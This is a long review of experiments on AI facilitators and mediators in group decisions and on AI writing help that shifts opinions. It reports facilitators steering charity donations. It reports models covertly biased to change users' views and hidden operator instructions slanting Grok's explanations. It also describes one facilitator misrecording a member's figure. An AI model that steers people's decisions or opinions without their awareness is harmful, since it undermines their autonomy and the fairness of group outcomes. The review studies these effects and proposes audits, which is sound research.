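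Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models did not differ reliably overall. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could move people in the same direction by quite different means. Their participants never met as a group, so the study measured influence on individuals, not on a joint decision.

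### Dividing 7,200 dollars among nine charities

Parisi and colleagues found signs of steering in two experiments designed mainly to measure agreement. In November 2025, groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. The results cover 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. Each group completed three rounds, with three charities in each. Members first divided a budget privately, then discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it again. The group's decision was the average of their final figures. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence over the real donations.

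The first experiment (204 people) compared three small, fast models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All had the same short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages. The second experiment (675 people) used only Gemini. Each group had three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that looked for common problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons. This last facilitator mostly asked questions.

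To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares members' differences over each charity with the differences among all nine of their figures:

α = 1 − (average squared difference within a charity / average squared difference among all figures)

They converted α to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100) / 4 and set negative scores to zero. Suppose two members want a 50/30/20 split and the third wants 20/30/50. The two averages are 400 and 350, so α is −0.14 and the score is 14. If the third member moves to 40/30/30, the score rises to 87. It reaches 100 whether all three choose 50/30/20 or all three choose 20/30/50. The score cannot reveal steering because it does not depend on which charity gains.

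The table shows the results of the second experiment.

| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Questioning facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Members' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
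| Share given to the Global Fund for Women | baseline | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly, but there was little room to do so because at least half of the rounds without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. But the facilitator may affect where the money goes. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the questioning facilitator than in rounds without one, which is about a sixth of the 33.3% each charity would get from an equal split. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unassisted groups did. This comparison is weaker because that experiment had no unassisted rounds, so it apparently relies on the other experiment's participants.

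Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory because they had not chosen their sample size for it. They made 18 comparisons, one for each of nine charities with each of two facilitators. Both results for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, low enough to survive a correction for that many comparisons. But if the test treated the three members of a group as independent observations, it overstated the evidence, because people who have just agreed on a split give nearly identical figures. The analysis also compared only final allocations. The researchers had every member's first allocation, and measuring the change from there would show more directly whether the facilitator had moved a group away from what its members wanted.

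### How a summary can move a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating unusual proposals. In one conversation, a group was dividing its budget between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20%, and another had given them nothing but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits, and the first member said that 50/50/0 would be fine too. Gemini then put 50/50/0 to the group, but also asked whether anyone wanted to keep a symbolic share for the orphans. Everyone accepted 50/50/0, and Gemini announced a final decision with more than two minutes left.

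All three members preferred the animal charities from the start, so they might have reached the same decision anyway. But a number that the facilitator repeats can become the reference point for the discussion, and people may assume that the facilitator supports it. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities whose shares varied more among unassisted groups, which fits this explanation because those charities attract more unusual proposals.

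Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Global Fund for Women lost more with the questioning facilitator than with the one meant mainly to summarise. Repeating unusual proposals would also consistently lower a charity's share only if most of those proposals were low. The repetition explanation may seem to conflict with *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which found that summaries underrepresent unusual opinions. Group size could explain the difference, since a summary can easily leave out one opinion in 300 but not one in three.

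Some facilitators influenced the discussion more directly. GPT-5 mini opened one conversation by offering three ready-made splits, and a member picked one. Later it averaged the members' figures but recorded 40% for a rainforest charity from someone who had just specified 20%. The mistake raised the charity's share of the proposed split from 14% to 21%, and time ran out before anyone replied.

### Why people preferred a facilitator

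Participants in the second experiment clearly preferred having a facilitator. Many said it included everyone, a theme in 90 comments from people who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 from those who preferred the questioning one. But according to the ratings and message counts in the table, members felt no more heard and participation was no more equal. In the first experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than 80% of the words in their conversations, and participants still preferred them to Haiku, which wrote less.

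Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, because a quiet member can feel included when a facilitator acknowledges their point, even if they write no more than before. The researchers also report that people trusted the process more in the conditions where steering occurred. But satisfaction was the same with and without a facilitator, so the evidence that people preferred having a facilitator is clearer than the evidence that they trusted the process more.

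### Biased help with writing an opinion

A model can also influence a decision before the group meets, by helping members write down their views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side.

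People with biased suggestions were about twice as likely to argue in their posts for the side the model favoured. The suggestions also affected answers to a later survey, in which 45% of those who wrote with a model that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most did not notice the bias. Even among people who disagreed with the model, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

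Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Biased suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a 5-point scale, more than reading the same arguments as a list did. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words shifted. The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand and found the same kind of shift on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers measured only short-term effects and deliberately biased the models, so the results show that such help can shift opinions, but not whether an ordinary assistant does.

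Tessler and colleagues propose giving participants help with writing their opinions. If that help were biased, the mediator could represent the written opinions perfectly and still produce a distorted result. An audit of the mediator alone, such as the test for biased statements in the Habermas Machine study, would miss the problem. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how a similar bias in rewording people's messages affects opinion across a network.

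### What an operator can change

The people who run a system can steer a group even if the model has no bias of its own. A council that asks "How should we close the high street?" leaves out the option of keeping it open. It can also steer the group through its instructions to the model, which members may never see. Jakesch and colleagues biased GPT-3 by placing a hidden request before each participant's text, asking it to explain why social media was good, or why it was bad. The model still tended to follow people who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the request just before the last sentence each person had written. A council could similarly instruct a facilitator to ask about air quality more often than about deliveries, and each question would still seem reasonable to the residents.

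The choice of when to stop can also affect the result. The Habermas Machine can run further rounds of critiques and revisions until it reaches a limit set in advance. Suppose that after one round the draft favours closing the street, and after two it favours keeping it open. An operator who could stop at any time could choose the result without changing a word of the draft. Fixing the number of rounds beforehand prevents this.

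### Members who overstate their views

Members may also try to move the result toward their own opinions. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) analyses this mathematically. In its model, each person has a true opinion and knows how the platform will combine the reported opinions. They want the result to be close to their true opinion, but misreporting has drawbacks, such as the risk of being contradicted. Distortion is the gap between the actual result and the one the same platform would have produced from honest reports.

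A simplified version with two people shows how this works. Suppose a mediator proposes the average of the sums that Maya and Tom name for Tom's monthly contribution. Maya honestly thinks £32 is right and Tom thinks £24, so honest answers would give £28. Each wants to minimise:

½ × (result − true view)² + (c/2) × (reported view − true view)²

Here c sets the size of the penalty for misreporting. If c is 0.25 and only Maya exaggerates, her best choice is to name £36, which raises the result to £30 and leaves Tom worse off for being honest. If both exaggerate, Maya names £40 and Tom £16. The average is £28 again, but the mediator now receives figures £24 apart when the real gap is £8, and might conclude that no compromise is possible.

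Using rankings limits what members can gain by exaggerating, because nobody can place a draft lower than last. But a member can still rank a strong rival last to help their favourite. In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, a member could also influence their predicted ranking by submitting a more extreme opinion than they hold. Complaining may help too, since minorities had more influence on the wording after the critique round. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input. The charity experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because groups gained influence by agreeing, so members had little reason to hold out.

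### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Warnings have had mixed results. In the second *Science Advances* experiment, warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that a disclaimer like the one on ChatGPT did not help either.

Warnings worked better in two other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. It persuaded them less if they had first read that it was biased towards the party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on classification tasks with a biased AI. In two of them, warned participants followed the AI's biased recommendations less.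 In the third, warned participants still followed wrong suggestions, but they repeated the bias less when they later worked alone.

People may find it easier to discount advice they recognise as advice than a phrase that appears in the middle of their own sentence. Discounting also has a drawback, because the warning about ChatGPT made people less receptive to a model instructed to be truthful. All these studies tested individuals, so a warning might work differently when other group members repeat the model's point.

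Instructing a facilitator to be neutral does not seem to be enough to keep it from affecting what a group decides. Parisi and colleagues told their summarising facilitator not to suggest allocations or introduce ideas, but the Global Fund for Women still received 3.8 points less in the rounds it facilitated. Other safeguards are still only proposals. Tessler and colleagues suggest having testers try to manipulate the system, looking for ways to detect insincere opinions, and designing rules that reward honesty or allow for strategic behaviour.

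### Why approval is an unsafe reward

Parisi and colleagues point out that developers often use people's preferences to train and select models. In their second experiment, participants preferred having a facilitator, although agreement and equality had not improved, and their preferences did not reflect where the money went. In the first, participants preferred GPT-5 mini to Haiku, although agreement rose more in the rounds with Haiku (27.9 points against 17.3, a difference that could be due to chance).

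Members' approval is unsafe as the only reward, even though the experiments do not show that people liked the facilitators because they steered decisions. If people like a habit that also moves decisions, such as confidently restating one proposal, training on approval will make that habit more common. Rewarding agreement as well would not solve the problem, because the group that agreed to give the orphans nothing would receive the full reward for agreement.

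A developer could instead penalise any difference from what unassisted groups decide, but that would also penalise the hiring facilitator for helping groups choose the best candidate. A narrower check would be to swap the names of two charities throughout a recorded discussion and compare the facilitator's messages for the two versions. If the facilitator consistently gave more prominence to proposals favouring the same charity in both versions, the preference would have come from the model, not the members.

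### An experiment to measure the effect

The city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues is a useful starting point because it included both human facilitators and unassisted groups. A similar experiment on charities could choose groups whose members initially disagree, which would avoid the ceiling that Parisi and colleagues encountered. The researchers would decide in advance to measure how far each group's final allocation moved from its members' first ones, count each group once, and use several models and prompts.

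The researchers could test the suggested mechanism by having the facilitator repeat one member's proposal, chosen at random. How far groups moved towards that proposal would show how much repetition matters. In other groups, they could give the facilitator a hidden instruction to favour a randomly chosen charity, which would show how much influence an operator could have. They would explain this afterwards and exclude those groups' decisions from the real donations.

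The experiment would have to be large. Parisi and colleagues had about 75 groups discuss each charity under each condition, and halving the margin of error would take about 300. The human facilitators would be worth the expense, because they may steer groups too, and an organiser choosing between a person and a model needs to know which steers them more.

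## One mediator serving many groups

A bias too small to matter in one group's decision can matter a great deal when the same model serves hundreds of groups. Suppose 100 towns each ask their residents whether to close the high street to cars, using the same mediator. Residents of one town may want their views to converge, because they have to live with one decision. But homogenisation, a loss of variety in views or wording, could happen across towns. If the mediator tends to propose weekend closure, towns with very different streets may all close them at weekends. Each town would have agreed to its own plan, but nobody would have decided that all 100 should have the same one. The towns would also learn less from each other, since none would have tried anything else.

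### Independent and shared biases

Suppose a mediator's bias raises or lowers support for closure, and these shifts average zero across all available mediators, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each of the 100 towns uses a different mediator and the biases are independent, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the average shift has a standard deviation of 5/√100, or 0.5 points. If all the towns share one mediator, they all get the same shift, so the standard deviation of the average stays at 5 points.

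Real models probably fall between these extremes, because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. If k mediators each serve the same number of towns, and the correlation between any two mediators' biases is ρ, then:

standard deviation of the average shift = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single mediator's bias. The table gives the result in points for σ = 5.

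| Mediators shared by 100 towns | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

With a correlation of 0.8, replacing one mediator with 100 removes only about a tenth of the risk. Variety also doesn't help any particular town, which still has one mediator with a typical bias of 5 points.

### Whether different models lean the same way

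In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested how models change the opinions in texts they edit. They used nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and human-written texts on 13 contested topics. The models either turned an argument into a social media post or improved an existing post, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. A set of five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. The bias is the edited text's score minus the original's.

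When Gemma 3 improved existing posts, it shifted the scores on all six topics in that dataset, towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Scores for both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump moved towards "in favour", so part of the effect may be a generally more positive tone rather than a political leaning. The other model families had largely similar biases, which Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest may come from overlapping training data.

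A model's stated opinion only roughly predicted its bias as an editor (correlation 0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but tended to make posts less favorable to it. No people judged the edits, so the estimated size of the bias depends on the classifiers.

*IssueBench* (2025) found the same kind of similarity on a larger scale. It combined 212 political issues with thousands of templates taken from real requests for writing help. Eight models from four families had "strikingly similar biases" on the vast majority of issues. Neither study gives a value of ρ for mediators, but both suggest that it is well above zero.

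Besides shared training data, the way training rewards answers may also be a cause, as *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) suggests. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, and a model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the view of an unknown user. If it gives each answer as often as people hold it, it matches 0.6² + 0.4², or 52% of the time. If it always gives the majority answer, it matches 60% of the time, and no other strategy does better. Separately trained models would therefore all learn to give the most common answer. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 did underrepresent minority views when the researchers had them answer survey questions on abortion and immigration, but this doesn't prove that the reward was the cause.

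### How a small bias grows as people respond to each other

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people keep reading each other's edited messages. They extended a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which other researchers have tested in experiments with people. At each step, a person's new opinion is:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they read

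The number λ is the person's stubbornness, or how much weight they keep giving to their starting opinion. The average can give some contacts more weight than others. The AI edits every message before anyone reads it. In the simplest version, it moves each opinion x part of the way towards its own neutral point ν:

edited opinion = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with a stubbornness of 0.2, and the model has m = 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.7. A message written at 0.5 comes out at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, so one edit moves it by only 0.02. After reading such messages, people move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. Their next messages start from there, the model edits them again, and opinion moves to 0.528 and then 0.536. It stops moving when the new opinion equals the old one:

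x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

The solution is x = 0.156/0.28, or about 0.557. The final shift of 0.057 is nearly three times the effect of one edit.

If everyone is equally stubborn and the total influence each person has on others is the same, the average opinion shifts by the bias of one edit multiplied by:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

This factor is 2.86 in the example. With a stubbornness of 0.5 it would be 0.91, so the final shift would be smaller than one edit. Amplification therefore depends on how readily people are influenced by what they read.

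The same equation applies to groups that never meet. Suppose the residents of one town all start at 0.3, those of another all start at 0.7, and both towns use this model. Both towns would stay where they were without editing, but the model's edits move the first to about 0.414 and leave the second at 0.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.286. The towns have become more alike without any contact, which is the kind of homogenisation that matters here.

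The researchers simulated about 80,000 Twitter users and their connections to see whether amplification would occur in a realistic network. Some of these users had Gemma edit their posts, and the size of its edits was based on the editing experiment. When 60% of users adopted the AI in the abortion simulations, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of edits. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. These users were simulated, and real ones might notice a slant, stop using the tool or hear about the topic elsewhere.

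### One instruction behind every explanation

An operator can also steer a shared model toward one side of an issue. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which its model Grok adds context to a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it with 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. They inserted each post into the instructions that X publishes for the feature and ran the result five times. Each run produced three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another model classified each claim's position.

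When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of Grok's claims supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% range of 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines for Grok one at a time. The guideline to offer "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of the 24 points, and without it the remaining bias was too small to distinguish from chance. The editing experiment had found a bias towards abortion rights in Gemma, so a model's instructions may matter as much as its training. One line in a platform's template also reaches more people than a town council's instruction, because it affects everyone who uses the feature.

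The audit covered one topic and posts from 2016. It also measured what Grok wrote, not whether reading it changed anyone's mind.

### Similar answers and similar writing

Models resemble each other in their ideas as well as their political leanings. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used a sentence encoder to score how similar the responses were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not bring real diversity.

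Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures overstate the problem. The original study compared its figures with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to add variety. Some homogeneity therefore remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

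Neither study compared the models with people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of models' metaphors for time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The team tried to collect human answers online but gave up because it suspected that AI had written most of them. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites other work in which collections of human writing were substantially more diverse than collections of model writing.

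Experiments test more directly how writing with AI changes people's own texts. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) recounts a study in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Essays by different authors became more alike with InstructGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar result for fiction. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but also made the stories more alike.

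*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, and it concerns political opinions, which a mediator also works from. In its main experiment, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version for them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities. The AI-assisted paragraphs received more uniform ratings than the human ones on 22 of the 29. When more than one model reliably shifted the ratings of a quality, they shifted them in the same direction.

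Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. With AI help, they seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). People whose own writing ranked near the bottom for apparent confidence gained 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than three. Some of this uniformity might be welcome, because it could give hesitant writers a fairer hearing. But if the residents of 100 towns all wrote their opinions with such help, the towns' opinions would sound more alike even before a mediator read them.

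### What the virtual assembly can show

The virtual assembly run by Tessler and colleagues is the closest real case of one mediator serving many groups. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of the assembly's nine questions.

People's opinions could have shifted for good reasons. If there are strong arguments for imprisoning fewer people, separate groups may well find them independently. Deliberative polls also shift opinion without an AI mediator. The shifts don't fit one party's programme either, since people became more favourable both to asylum seekers and to encouraging national pride.

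A common influence could also explain it. On all five questions, people moved towards agreeing with the proposal as worded, and most of the edits in the Tsirtsis experiment also moved towards "in favour". This similarity is only suggestive, because the Habermas Machine used an older model for a different task.

The team's bias test found no reliable sign of a slant, though with a wide margin of error, and it can't show which of the two explanations is right. It only compared groups that received more statements on the "agree" side with groups that received fewer, so it is least able to detect a bias that moves every group equally, which is the kind a shared mediator would produce. For example, if the machine explained the case for fewer prisoners slightly better than the case against, and this moved every group by five points, the average shift would rise by five points, but the test would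 find nothing because no group would have moved further than another.

### Shared assistants in chats and at work

By late 2026, large companies had put assistants into many of the places where groups talk. In April, OpenAI announced that teams on its business and education plans could create shared agents for complex tasks and long-running work (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company introduced a shared hub for projects and personal agents in September. ChatGPT was also coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams.

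WhatsApp users could bring Meta AI into a group chat by tagging it, but in September some reported that this had stopped working. WhatsApp had not confirmed any change, according to The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026). Another feature, Side Chat, lets people consult the assistant while they chat with friends and family (Mallick, 2026, *Whatsapp Introduces New Side Chat with Meta AI*). If the flatmates Maya and Tom both used it during a quarrel, the same model would be advising them separately.

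Users may get more choice of AI agents. The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) reports a test version in which people could add agents from other companies, days after the EU had made Meta reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants. Companies can withdraw these features quickly. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool to improve users' posts, but it dropped the tool in 2026.

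These products are general assistants, and none of the announcements describes a mediator trained to find agreement. But a team could easily ask its assistant to sum up a disagreement and propose a way forward, and many teams would then rely on the same few models.

### Using several models

The obvious remedy is to use more than one mediator. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with 247 people who each wrote two short essays. Some wrote alone, some with either Claude or ChatGPT as an assistant, and some with both. In the last group, each model had a different role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence.

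The average similarity between different people's ideas was 0.735 for those who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant, a small but statistically reliable rise. With two assistants it was 0.737, almost the same as without AI, but the difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The two assistants also had separate roles, so the experiment cannot show whether the second model or the division of work preserved the variety. More of the people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused.

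Kumar and colleagues randomly gave some of these writers Claude and others ChatGPT, and the writers' ideas still became more alike. Assigning models at random would reduce a bias specific to one model, but it can't remove a bias that the models share. It is more useful for finding biases specific to one model.

In a mediator that works like the Habermas Machine, the reward model also influences the result. If an organiser collected drafts from five companies but used the same reward model to choose between them, every group's result would still depend on that one model. To make the results independent, the organiser would need different reward models, preferably trained on ratings from different people.

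### Publishing alternatives and auditing across groups

Organisers could also publish the best draft from each model, along with one written by a resident, before the town chooses. Less common ideas are often available, since some models in Schaeffer and colleagues' test offered metaphors other than rivers. Asking for something original reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, though it did not reliably increase the number of distinct ideas. Röttger and colleagues' writers rarely changed a text once the AI had written it, so residents should probably see the alternatives together instead of receiving one draft with permission to edit it.

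An audit across groups would look for shifts that many groups share, which no single group could detect from its own records. A town can see that its own residents moved five points towards closure, but not that residents of nearly every other town did too. The provider is best placed to collect records from many towns but has the least reason to publish them. The audit of X was possible because the company publishes its instructions to Grok. EU law requires very large platforms to have independent audits, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the law would treat a slant in edited posts as a risk that platforms must address.

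Finding a bias is easier than removing it. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI writing help from making people seem more extreme. It didn't work to warn the writers or to instruct the model to preserve their position. They then trained reward models to predict how readers would perceive a writer's position, and had the system choose the draft that distorted it least. This reduced the effect by 54.6%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. A company that competes for users has little reason to accept that loss, so this remedy may depend on customers or regulators to require it.

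### The comparison that would settle the matter

Researchers would have to repeat the assembly with different mediators to separate the effect of good reasons from that of a common influence. Groups from the same population would discuss the same questions in the same weeks, so that news events affected them all equally, and researchers would randomly assign each group to one of three conditions. Some groups would use one of several trained mediators, built by different companies on different models. Others would have a human mediator who followed the same procedure, and the rest would talk without a mediator for the same length of time.

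If the groups moved the same way under every condition, including the unassisted ones, the arguments would best explain the shift. If only the groups with AI mediators moved, the models would share an influence that people do not have. A shift only in one model's groups would reveal that model's bias. The researchers should also compare how much final positions and statements varied between groups, because a mediator could make groups more alike without changing their average position.

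The experiment would need far more groups than the assembly, which had 200 members in about 40 groups. If the shift in opinion has a standard deviation of 20 points across groups, the experiment would need about 250 groups in each of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. It would also need many questions, because a model that is neutral about prisons may still be biased about asylum.

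## Whether agreeing on a text leads people to act together

A town's residents might all endorse a statement in favour of closing the high street at weekends. But the plan works only if drivers park further away and shopkeepers change their delivery times, and each person would prefer to leave that effort to the others. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not face this problem, because their discussions had no consequences for them. Groups in the charity experiments did direct real money, but the researchers paid it out, so no member had to keep a promise.

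Economic games measure cooperation more directly. In the three experiments below, people played for real money and chose whether to help their group at a cost to themselves. AI systems that were not language models set the rules or suggested changes. The players never agreed on a text, so the results show what can make people cooperate, but not whether agreeing on a group statement does.

### A rule trained to win votes

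*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins (1.6/4) for each coin they contribute. Each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. Contributions fell over the rounds under this rule.

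Two other rules pay players in proportion to what they contribute. One is based on the number of coins each player put in, and the other on the share of their own coins that they put in. Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute both of their coins. The fund then grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
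|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule rewards generosity, but in this example the richer player gets back only half of what they put in. In the experiment, poorer players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, while richer players did not.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to train an AI to design a more popular rule, rewarding it for votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final paid game. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the equal split, 60.8% against payment by coins and 54.5% against payment by share. It had no reliable lead over payment by share in the most unequal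 groups.

The AI's rule also paid mostly by share, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. People therefore voted for a rule that penalised free riders.

A second AI learned from simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win. The richer player soon stopped contributing, the group earned less, and 57.2% of participants preferred the first AI's rule. Favouring the majority failed because the majority needed the richer player's coins. A minority with nothing the majority needs would not be protected in this way. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), acknowledges that training on votes could favour majorities at the expense of minorities, and suggests changing the training objective to prevent this.

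The AI also did better than people given the same job. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour as referees who would divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Among 244 new players, 63.3% voted for the AI's rule over the referees' divisions. The referees tended to pay too little to poorer players who had given most of what they had.

### A shared resource that can run out

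A later experiment replaced votes with earnings. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave four players a common pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out units from the pool, and each player keeps some and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if the pool is empty.

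If the manager hands out all 200 units, the players must return about 71% of them (1/1.4) to refill the pool. When each player receives 50 and returns 36, the pool recovers and everyone keeps 14. If one player keeps all 50, the pool for the next round falls to about 151.

The researchers again trained the AI manager on simulated players, but rewarded it for the total amount players kept over the whole game. They then compared it with three simple rules in 160 groups of people, 40 for the AI manager and 40 for each rule.

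| Rule for sharing the pool | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | All four |
| Half equally, half by last round's returns | 30% | All four |
| By last round's returns | 60% | Never all four |
| AI manager | 65% | All four in more than half of these games |

Sharing the pool according to what players had previously returned kept many games going, but it permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, because they received nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return. The AI manager typically excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It was also stricter when the pool was low. Koster and colleagues report that total earnings were about 150% higher under the AI manager than under the best simple rule, and more equally spread.

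They then wrote a formula that imitates the AI. With R units in the pool, the manager shares a fraction (R/200)²² equally and divides the rest according to what each player returned in the last round. The manager therefore shares all of a full pool of 200 units equally, but only about 10% of a pool of 180. In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under this formula as under the AI, and earnings within groups were more equal.

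The researchers next trained a new version of the AI on the extra data. Groups earned more with it than with the formula, but the earnings were less evenly distributed. Players clearly preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand, and they thought it did more to encourage cooperation. The comparison was uneven because the instructions explained how the formula worked but said only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

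### Moving free riders among people who cooperate

The AI controlled the money in both of these games. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that could only make recommendations. Sixteen people were each linked to some of the others, their neighbours, in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player cooperated with either all their neighbours or none. Cooperating cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. A player with four neighbours could pay $0.20 to give them $0.40 in total, or pay nothing and still collect from any neighbours who cooperated.

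After each round, the AI recommended links to make or break, and the players accepted or refused. Its reward in training combined the players' accumulated money with the quality of its recommendations. The researchers compared the AI with a fixed network, random recommendations and an older strategy that separates free riders from cooperative players. On average, about 70% of players cooperated in the first round.

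| Condition | Players cooperating in the final round |
|---|---|
| Fixed network | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 57.0% |
| Separating free riders | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 77.7% |

Only the AI planner raised cooperation above its starting level. It broke links between free riders but left each free rider with a few cooperative neighbours. McKee and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simple set of probabilities and got similar results with 14 new groups. Cooperation fell under two other planners that created many links without regard to people's behaviour, so having more contacts was not enough to raise it.

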